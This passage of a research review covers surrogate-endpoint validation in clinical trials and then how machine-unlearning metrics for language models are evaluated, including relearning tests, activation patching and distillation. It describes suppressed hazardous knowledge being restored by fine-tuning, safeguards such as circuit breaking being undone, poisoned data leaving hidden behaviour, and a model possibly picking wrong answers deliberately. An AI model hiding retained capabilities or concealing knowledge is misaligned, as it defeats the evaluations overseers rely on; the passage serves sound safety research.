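A high R-squared does not guarantee that an improvement in the surrogate means an improvement in the outcome. Suppose the line across past trials is

effect on outcome = −1 + 2 × effect on surrogate

and every trial lies exactly on it. The trial-level R-squared is 1, but a treatment that improves the surrogate by 0.4 makes the outcome worse by 0.2. The treatments might share a side effect that costs patients one point, which only a large enough gain in the surrogate can outweigh.

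Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006 to deal with this. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a benefit in the outcome. At this threshold, the lower end of the prediction interval for a new trial is zero. If the scatter of past trials around the line above makes the interval extend 2 points on either side, the threshold is 1.5, because −1 + 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 0. A treatment that improves the surrogate by 1 has a predicted benefit of 1 point, but the interval runs from −1 to 3, so harm remains plausible.

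Regulators and insurers can apply such a threshold more easily than an R-squared, which has no natural passing mark. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has proposed fixed cut-offs, but Weir and Taylor think that context should matter too. But the threshold has the same weakness as the line it is derived from. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, note that the threshold is of limited use to anyone with only one earlier trial.

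### Three sources of the surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that a surrogate can pass the usual validation tests, whether causal or based on many trials, and still produce a surrogate paradox like the one in the arrhythmia trial. The paradox can arise in three ways.

The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a one-unit rise in the surrogate might bring 2 points of benefit. A drug that raises the surrogate by one unit but has a side effect that does 3 points of harm would then leave patients 1 point worse off. The heart-rhythm drugs probably harmed patients this way. A bypass can also help patients, in which case the surrogate understates the benefit.

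Surrogate and outcome may also have a common cause. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, give an example in which half of the population has some trait X that raises both:

S = Z + aX + random noise

T = −Z + aX + random noise

In this example, the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1, where higher is better. A trait also influences both, with a strength set by the number a. When a is 10, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as a grows. The surrogate has no effect on the outcome, but it looks excellent because the trait affects both much more than the treatment does.

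In their example, the common cause hides harm that comes from a bypass. A common cause can also hide harm that the surrogate itself does. Healthier people might have more of some protein in their blood even though the protein slowly damages arteries. A drug that raised the protein would then improve the surrogate and shorten lives without any separate side effect. Randomizing the drug would not remove the misleading correlation, because the trial doesn't randomize the protein.

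The paradox can arise without a bypass or a common cause if the people whose surrogate the treatment raises are not the ones whose outcome depends on it most. Suppose a treatment works only through the surrogate, and a higher surrogate benefits everyone. In 80% of people the treatment raises the surrogate by 1, and each unit adds 1 point of benefit. In the other 20% it lowers the surrogate by 1, and each unit is worth 10 points.

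| | 80% of people | 20% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in surrogate | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Benefit per unit of surrogate | 1 point | 10 points | 2.8 points |
| Change in benefit | +1 point | −10 points | −1.2 points |

The surrogate rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while benefit changes by 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 points. A researcher who knew only the averages would multiply 0.6 by 2.8 and predict a gain of 1.68 points. That calculation leaves out the covariance between how far the treatment moves a person's surrogate and how much that person's outcome depends on it:

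average change in benefit = (average change in surrogate × average benefit per unit) + covariance

−1.2 = 1.68 − 2.88

The covariance is negative here because the surrogate falls in the people who need it most. If researchers could identify the 20% in advance, they could analyze the two groups separately and predict the harm.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox when higher values of both the surrogate and the outcome are better. First, within each treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, so that the share of patients above any given value is at least as large in the treated group as in the untreated group. Third, treated patients must do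 at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value, which excludes a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. The drug in the earlier example, which moved half of its patients to 0 and half to 3, fails the second condition because no untreated patient was as low as 0.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) restates a version that Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 to account for common causes. Its requirements must hold within every group of people who share the same values of those causes. The treatment in the 80-and-20 example fails these requirements because it lowers the surrogate within the smaller group. Because the conditions concern averages, some individuals can experience the paradox even when the conditions hold.

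Xu and colleagues show that a surrogate can also mislead without any paradox. This can happen when a treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome for everyone, but the people whose surrogate improves most are those whose outcome improves least. Suppose a characteristic X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, and the treatment improves the surrogate by 2 + X and the outcome by 2 − X. Treating everyone is right by either measure. But if a health service could treat only half the population and chose the people with the largest surrogate gains, it would treat everyone with X above 0.5. Their outcomes would improve by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 1.5 for people chosen at random and 1.75 for the half who would benefit most.

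### What researchers can test

In a new trial that measures only the surrogate, researchers can test whether the treatment improved it, whether its whole distribution moved upward, and whether the effect exceeds a threshold from earlier trials. Evidence linking the surrogate to the outcome has to come from earlier trials that measured both. One large trial that measured both is enough to test Prentice's main condition, estimate the proportion explained, or check whether treated patients do worse than untreated ones at the same surrogate value. Estimating the trial-level R-squared or the surrogate threshold effect requires several such trials.

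Some conditions cannot be tested with any of these data. No trial can show which patients would have had the same surrogate value whichever treatment they received, prove that a treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate, or rule out an unmeasured common cause. Principal stratification does involve quantities that nobody can verify, but Xu and colleagues are too harsh when they say the same of nearly all surrogate criteria. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), for example, offers conditions that involve only observed data.

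Even when researchers can test a condition, the result applies only to the trial in which they tested it. A new trial that relies on the surrogate hasn't measured the outcome, so researchers must assume that the old relationship still holds. Hsiao and colleagues propose examining how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. They take the curve that links surrogate to outcome in the earlier trial, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate the new treatment's effect on the outcome under each. The conclusion is fairly safe if only drastic alterations produce harm, but not if slight ones do. Researchers still have to decide which alterations are plausible, and they can't determine that from the earlier data.

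The assumption is weakest when the new treatment works differently from the old ones. Suppose that in the 80-and-20 example, several older drugs each raised the surrogate by the same amount in everyone who took it, though some drugs raised it more than others. Each unit of increase added 2.8 points on average, so the trial results would have fallen on a straight line, with a trial-level R-squared of 1. If people in the two groups had similar surrogate values to begin with, each trial would also have met Prentice's main condition. The new treatment raises the surrogate by an average of 0.6, so the line predicts a gain of 1.68 points, but patients lose an average of 1.2 points. No one could have predicted this loss from the older trials, because none of the older drugs lowered the surrogate in the vulnerable 20%.

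Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare two cholesterol drugs. Smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the cancer in smokers.

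Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about how often any surrogate would qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, men in the intervention group improved their blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the trial did not find the expected difference in deaths from coronary disease. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to help and may never make up for the earlier exposure. A man whose cholesterol has just fallen to a healthy level would then be at greater risk than a man who has always had that level, although both have the same surrogate value.

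Prentice allowed that evidence for one treatment could support using the surrogate for closely related ones. Freedman and colleagues similarly found the results of the cholestyramine trial encouraging for cholesterol as a surrogate, at least for drugs with a similar mechanism. Cholestyramine lowers cholesterol by binding bile acids in the gut, a mechanism quite different from torcetrapib's.

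## Unlearning scores in place of a retrained model

Unlike cardiologists, researchers who try to remove data from a language model can obtain the ideal reference when the model is small, because retraining it without that data takes little compute. Since 2025 they have used such retrained models to check the scores that normally stand in for retraining.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In the formal version that Yoon and colleagues give, D is the full training data, F is the forget set (the part whose influence a developer wants to remove) and R is the retain set (everything else). Training involves chance, so training twice on R produces two slightly different models. The reference is therefore a whole distribution of possible retrained models. An unlearning method is exact if

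distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

Large models rarely allow this, so most work aims for approximate unlearning:

distance between the two distributions ≤ τ

Researchers choose both the tolerance τ and the distance, which can compare the models' weights or their behavior. One strict choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals' data. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

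P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other, so even a perfect test could hardly tell them apart.

A distance based on answers is much easier to measure but weaker, since a model can match a retrained model's answers and still relearn the removed material faster than the retrained model would.

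### What four benchmarks measure

The TOFU benchmark contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a chatbot on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a model fine-tuned without those authors' pairs has no other way to learn about them, and producing such a model takes little computation.

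| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measurements | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Probabilities of correct and wrong answers | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Word overlap with the originals, and membership inference | For membership inference |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge about famous subjects | Fill-in-the-blank and other questions, including adversarial ones | No |
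| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No |

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. MUSE compares how well such attempts work on the unlearned and retrained models. For word overlap, however, it counts a lower score as better.

TOFU's main score, "forget quality", is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to wrong answers and to a paraphrase of the correct one. Researchers calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned and retrained models, and compare the two sets of ratios with a statistical test. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value, so 0 means no detectable difference and −5 means a p-value of 0.00001. Yoon and colleagues note that several later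 papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting.

### Why a lower score can be worse

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. It combined four measures of remaining knowledge into one forgetting score, where 1 means no sign of the knowledge. The retrained model, which had never seen the forget set's authors, scored only 0.31. It could still predict stock phrases such as "the author's full name is" and guess some answers. A method called GradDiff, which raises the model's error on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set, scored 0.97.

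GradDiff therefore looks three times as good as the ideal reference. But it scored only 0.003 out of 1 on membership inference, where the score measures similarity to the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues ranked GradDiff last of eight methods when they combined forgetting, membership inference and general usefulness, but first when they left out membership inference, the only one of the three that used the retrained model. A developer without a retrained model would therefore have chosen GradDiff, even though it was the least similar to the retrained model on membership inference.

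Scores can also fall while the model retains the knowledge. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's reply from 1.00 to 0.20. But the reply still contained the sensitive detail, the word "English", in a rephrased sentence.

Even a comparison with a retrained model can mislead if it covers only a few chosen answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove 1% of the TOFU data from an 8-billion-parameter model. The forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. TOFU scores paraphrased answers, and the method had made those less likely without removing the original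 answers. When the original wording was scored instead, the forget quality was −31.05. A score of −5.03 still indicates a clear difference from the retrained model, but a developer using the score to choose between methods would have seen a large improvement.

Cho and colleagues propose comparing everything the two models might say. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate

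distance = average of log(P_retrained ÷ P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned ÷ P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

By this measure, many methods that scored nearly perfectly on the usual metrics left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. These methods improved the surrogate but made the real target worse, as the heart-rhythm drugs did. This doesn't show that the models kept the knowledge, because the distance has no upper limit and becomes very large if a model refuses questions that a retrained model would answer with a wrong guess.

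### The OpenUnlearning meta-evaluation

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, which involves 400 questions.

They first trained 60 models, controlling which ones learned the facts about the target authors. They trained 30 on those facts, written as the original questions and answers, as the same questions with paraphrased answers, or as biographies. They trained the other 30 without those facts, some on the retain set alone and others also on the target questions with wrong answers or on biographies of real celebrities. These variants make it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting a familiar format.

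Each metric then scored all 60 models. A metric's "faithfulness" is its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to a randomly chosen model without it. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The researchers also found the cut-off that best separated the two groups.

The second part used about 400 models that had gone through unlearning. For each metric, the researchers kept only models that the metric judged to have forgotten and that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness. They then made two changes to see whether the judgment would hold:

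- **Quantization** stores a model's weights with less precision, here 4 bits each. This adds no information, so a metric that finds more knowledge afterward had probably missed some before. The score is the knowledge measured before divided by the knowledge measured after, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Relearning** trains the model once through the forget set. A retrained model also learns from this, so the score is the retrained model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, again up to 1. If the metric rises by 0.2 in the retrained model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the score is 0.4.

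The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. This penalizes a metric that always gives the same number, which would be perfectly stable but useless.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

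Extraction strength, which ranked first among 12 metrics, measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. If an answer has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model needs the first 5 to produce the rest, the extraction strength is 0.75. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that many papers report, often gave similar scores to models with and without the knowledge. The truth ratio separated those models best, but many models that had forgotten the knowledge according to this metric relearned it suspiciously fast.

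Faithfulness shows agreement across models, not the effect of an intervention. The evidence that once supported counting extra heartbeats as a surrogate had the same limitation. None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. Each had either been trained on the facts normally or never trained on them, whereas an unlearned model may retain a fact but have been trained not to output it. The quantization and relearning tests only partly fill this gap, because they check whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is correct.

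### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics, using 150 unlearned models for the stability tests. One of the metrics was the paper's own Unlearning Depth Score, which measures knowledge inside the model instead of in its answers.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. Activation patching replaces the activations at one layer with those from another model and then lets the computation continue. The Unlearning Depth Score needs the original model, the retrained model and the unlearned model, and it works as follows:

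1. Give the original model a question and the start of its answer, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and record the log-probability of the key phrase, "historical fiction".
2. At one layer, swap in the retrained model's activations. The log-probability falls by some amount A, because the retrained model lacks the fact. Repeat this for every layer and keep those where A exceeds 0.05.
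3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations and call the fall B. If unlearning erased the fact at that layer, B should be about as large as A. If the fact is still there, the original model can use it and B will be near 0.
4. Calculate B ÷ A for each layer, limited to between 0 and 1, and average the results, giving more weight to layers with a larger A.

A score of 1 means that the fact is as absent as in the retrained model, and 0 means that it is intact. In the "historical fiction" example, Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. At layer 13, A was 1.299 and B was 0.299, so only 23% of the fact was gone. The score over all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, an older technique that translates activations directly into words, gave 0.801 for the same example. Unlearning had changed the form of the activations enough that direct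 translation failed, but the original model's later layers could still decode them.

Lee and colleagues also changed the stability tests. The old formulas penalized a metric only if it measured unusually fast relearning or more knowledge after quantization. But quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whether or not it knows the answer. The new formulas penalize unexpected changes in either direction.

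| Metric | Needs a retrained model | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Yes | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | Yes | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | No | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the answer | No | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | No | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
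| Truth ratio | No | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | No | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |

The stability figures depend heavily on the formula and on the models in the test. Membership inference scored 0.48 under quantization in the first study and 0.923 in the second. The change in formula explains part of this gap, since a metric that doubles after quantization gets 0.5 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one. Lee and colleagues designed both the winning metric and the revised test, but their metric also came first on faithfulness, which they measured the same way Dorna and colleagues did.

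Examining a model's internals does not by itself make a score faithful. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, had a faithfulness of only 0.648. An earlier study of image classifiers, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025), removed 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that some unlearned models came close to the retrained model in accuracy. By CKA, all of them remained more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. Their internals clearly differed from those of retrained models, but if CKA is as weak a detector for images as it is for text, this difference is weak evidence of how much knowledge they kept.

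The Unlearning Depth Score also has a limitation. Because it is capped at 1, it cannot distinguish a model that matches the retrained one from a model whose activations are badly damaged. In a comparison of eight methods, UNDIAL had the highest depth score, 0.871, but scored only 0.091 for similarity to the retrained model on membership inference. Lee and colleagues recommend using both measures.

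### Scores that work without a retrained model

The best metric meant to stand in for a retrained model itself requires a retrained model. It is useful for developing unlearning methods on small models, but a company that could retrain its leading system would not need unlearning, because it could release the retrained model instead.

Lee and colleagues offer a version of the score that skips step 2 and averages B over all layers and questions. It ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so a developer can use it to choose the best of several methods. But without A the score has no fixed scale, so the developer cannot tell whether even the best method removed enough, which a court that had ordered the removal of pirated novels would want to know.

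Among the metrics that need only the unlearned model's outputs, extraction strength did best in both studies. Its overall score of 0.875 is not far below the logit lens's and much better than ROUGE's, which is good reason to choose it if only one output score can be used. But it also lacks a natural passing mark. The right value is whatever a retrained model would get, and the researchers found their cut-off by training models with and without the facts. Membership inference has the further problem of needing texts that closely resemble the forget set but were never in the training data. Dorna and colleagues could generate more invented authors for this purpose, but a company removing a real novelist's books from a model can't generate more novels by that novelist.

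### One billion parameters and invented authors

Both studies ranked the metrics on a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned about invented authors during a short fine-tuning run. Leading models are far larger and learn most of what they know in pretraining, often from many documents that state the same fact in different ways. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not reflect how models learn and forget in practice.

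The Unlearning Depth Score roughly followed the share of missing facts at every model size Lee and colleagues tested. They applied it to models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had never seen 10% or 50% of the target facts. The scores were about 0.15 and 0.50 at 1 billion parameters, and 0.10 and 0.46 at 8 billion. But the test included only models trained on less data, not unlearned models.

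The metrics can rank differently on another model and task. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, repeated the meta-evaluation on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about people shown in images. Two measures of word overlap scored highest overall, BLEU at 0.950 and a version of ROUGE at 0.921. The truth ratio was less faithful than in the first study (0.81 against 0.95) but far more stable under relearning (0.99 against 0.43). Extraction strength was not among the 13 metrics they tested.

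These results may reflect the task more than word overlap itself. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on the target facts correctly answered 13.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions about them, compared with 12.5% for the retrained model. A model that shows so little of what it has learned has little to regain, so most output scores will look stable under relearning. The original ranking might therefore hold up better on a task that models learn well. But for now, a developer can't assume that the best metric for one model and dataset is the best for another.

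### What should count as "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, with a retrained model as the standard. They would give other goals other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

They mainly argue that the training data sets no standard for these goals. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover facts about his life, the plots of his books, quotations from them or discussions of the film versions. Deciding what it covers is a matter of policy. A forget set, by contrast, is a list of documents, and what a model would have been like without them is a factual question, even if answering it takes a lot of compute.

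The distinction also affects what a test must check. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions copied without permission from a competitor's AI, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company then makes the model refuse the copied problems, the model will pass a test that covers only those problems but keep the skill it gained. Under the strict definition, the model must also lose whatever part of that skill a retrained model would lack. Poisoned data, which someone plants to give a model a hidden bad behavior, raises the same issue. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behavior.

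One objection is that a retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It might still reveal a private fact that appears in another document, or make up a false answer because it no longer has the true one. Yoon and colleagues accept this but reply that removing data was never a guarantee of secrecy or accuracy, and that a developer who wants those should say so and test for them. Another suggestion is to keep "unlearning" as a broad term and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". They consider this reasonable as long as each qualifier determines what evidence a paper must provide. The dispute is therefore mainly about stating which reference a score stands in for, rather than about the word itself.

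For capability suppression, the retrained model is the wrong reference. A developer who uses WMDP wants a chatbot that cannot help someone build a weapon. A model retrained without certain virology papers might still work out the dangerous steps from textbooks, so the chatbot should have less dangerous knowledge than that model. For this purpose a lower score is better, at least down to the level of random guessing, provided the model keeps its harmless knowledge. A score well below guessing would suggest that the model can still identify the right answers but selects others.

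The result of a relearning test also means different things for the two goals. For data removal, an unlearned model passes if it relearns no faster than a retrained one, even if both take only minutes. For suppression, relearning within minutes is a failure whatever the retrained model does, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could restore the dangerous knowledge just as quickly.

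## Models that match the retrained model's answers but relearn faster

Most unlearning scores compare models by their answers, so a model that gave exactly the same answers as a retrained model would pass nearly all of them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built the ideal reference at small scale and trained an ordinary model to copy its outputs. The copy's answers nearly matched the reference's, but it picked up the removed skill much faster than the reference did.

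### Copying a model that never saw Korean

They first trained two language models with 100 million parameters each. The original model learned from about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the retrained model learned only from the English. Then they converted the original model by training it to imitate the retrained one on both English and Korean text. This training reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero only if their predictions are identical. The divergence is one of the two terms in the distance that Cho and colleagues used. It fell almost to zero, so the converted model had become as bad at Korean as a model that had never learned any.

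Lee and colleagues then gave both models a relearning test on Korean text. They repeated it with different training settings, because one badly chosen setting could make a model look more resistant to relearning than it is. The converted model relearned Korean faster than the retrained model under every setting.

A third model, the control, started from random weights and learned to imitate the retrained model in the same way as the converted model did. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the retrained model. Both copies had processed Korean text while learning to imitate, so that exposure cannot explain why the converted model relearned faster. Both also matched the retrained model closely, so small remaining differences in their outputs are an unlikely explanation. The most likely cause is that the converted model started from weights that had once supported Korean.

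The same thing happened with arithmetic in models of 300 million parameters. The original model had learned all four basic operations, and the retrained model had learned only addition and subtraction. After the original model was trained to copy the retrained model's outputs, it still recovered multiplication and division much faster than the retrained model learned them. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result shows that two models can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in how fast they learn the missing skills.

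A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. For input *x*, it outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. In model A, *a* is 0 and *b* is 5. In model B, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1. Both models output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose someone now trains both to output 5*x*, starting with *x* = 1. The first step of ordinary gradient training changes *a* 50 times as much in A as in B, and each unit of *a* has 50 times as much effect on A's output, so A's output moves 2,500 times as far. Model A already had a useful value of *b*, but *a* = 0 kept it from affecting the output. The converted Korean model may have retained its skill in a similar way, although the experiment does not show which weights preserved it.

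### Which property, and which retrained model

Whether this difference matters depends on how people will use the model. If a company keeps the weights private and users can only chat with the model, its outputs are most of what matters. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so how quickly it regains a dangerous skill matters too. Before choosing a test, a developer therefore has to decide which properties of the retrained model the unlearned model should share.

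The developer also has to decide what the retrained model should never have seen. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe two references. One is a model retrained without the specific examples in the forget set. The other is a model retrained without any example of the behavior that the forget set illustrates. The first is the right reference when a person wants their own records deleted. A developer who has collected some examples of dangerous advice and wants the model to lose the whole ability should use the second.

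A membership inference test might find no trace of the collected examples even though the model learned the same advice from other documents. In the Korean experiment, the two references are the same because the retrained model had not learned from any Korean documents. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set of examples to leave out.

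### Distillation as a remedy

The control model also suggested distillation as a remedy. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it may not inherit abilities that the teacher has but no longer shows. Developers who need unlearning have no retrained model to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models.

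The experiments tested three unlearning methods on the Korean and arithmetic tasks. The distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the retrained model. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the weakest result came from RMU, which pushes a model's internal activations on unwanted material in a random direction. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

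Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the model stays as it was, and if α is 1, nothing remains of its old weights. More damage made relearning slower but required more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the retrained model did, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining without the unwanted data requires someone to find all of it first.

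The results were less clear when UNDO was used to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Relearning slowed, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They also had no retrained version of that model, so they could not measure how close its relearning speed came to the ideal.

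Copying outputs worked so well in the Korean experiment because the retrained model was available to copy. Many unlearning methods use only the forget set, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods cannot reliably match even the retrained model's behavior. Developers usually train language models in stages, and experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed that the effect of these methods depends on the order of the stages. A method that ignores the order may therefore match the retrained model in one case and not in another.

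### Comparing internal representations

If comparing models' outputs is not enough, researchers can also compare their internals. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They trained ten models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, leaving out one of its ten classes. Each model used a different random seed so that they could measure how much retrained models normally vary.

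They measured internal similarity with CKA, where 1 means identical geometry. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84, and all seven unlearning methods scored below this range. They also tested four of these methods by retraining on five images of the forgotten class, counting a model as recovered when it reached 90% accuracy on new images of that class.

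| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class before the test | Similarity to retrained models | Runs that recovered | Passes through the images needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
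| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

POUR-D and SSD fit the pattern of the Korean experiment. Judging by their outputs, they had forgotten the class, but they relearned it sooner than the retrained models did and kept more of their other abilities. SCRUB's fast recovery means little, because by then it misclassified every image from the other classes.

However, internal similarity to the retrained models predicted relearning speed poorly. Amnesiac was the least similar but never recovered the class, and POUR-D was slightly more similar than SSD but recovered sooner. The comparison is rough because each method had only three runs, but it is consistent with CKA's poor record of detecting knowledge in language models.

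A more direct check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. If the probe can pick out the forgotten class, the activations still distinguish it from the others. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that probes often recovered nearly the original accuracy. After unlearning with a method called Random-label, a CIFAR-10 model never identified the forgotten class correctly, but a probe did so 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the original model.

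A probe also identified the class 77% of the time in a model retrained without it, because features learned from other images helped to distinguish images of the missing class. That was 15 percentage points below the earlier result. On one class of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the probe reached 85% in the retrained model and 79% after Random-label, which was 6 points lower. Without a retrained model for comparison, successful probing is therefore not evidence that a model remembers its old training data.

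*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares an unlearned model's weights with a retrained model's by testing models that lie on a straight line between them. If performance changes smoothly along the line, the two models probably rely on similar mechanisms. Of the methods tested, only negative preference optimization was smoothly connected to retraining on measures of forgetting, although most had kept a similar level of general usefulness.

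It is debatable whether an unlearned model needs to resemble a retrained one this closely. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares models layer by layer and concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the retrained model's internals. This is reasonable if success means similar behavior, including after further training. If the aim is to remove every trace of the data, an internal difference is worth investigating but does not show whether a trace remains.

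### Pretraining on filtered data

At a larger scale, the nearest thing to a retrained model is one pretrained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One used unfiltered data. For others, a filter first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining.

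The unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, but always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a test in which the model did not see the options together. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these tests and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

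The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The filtered models are only an approximate reference, because keyword filters remove some harmless biology and can miss relevant documents that use other words. The filtered models also answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An exactly retrained model would probably do the same, so matching it would not prevent a chatbot from using dangerous information that someone supplies.

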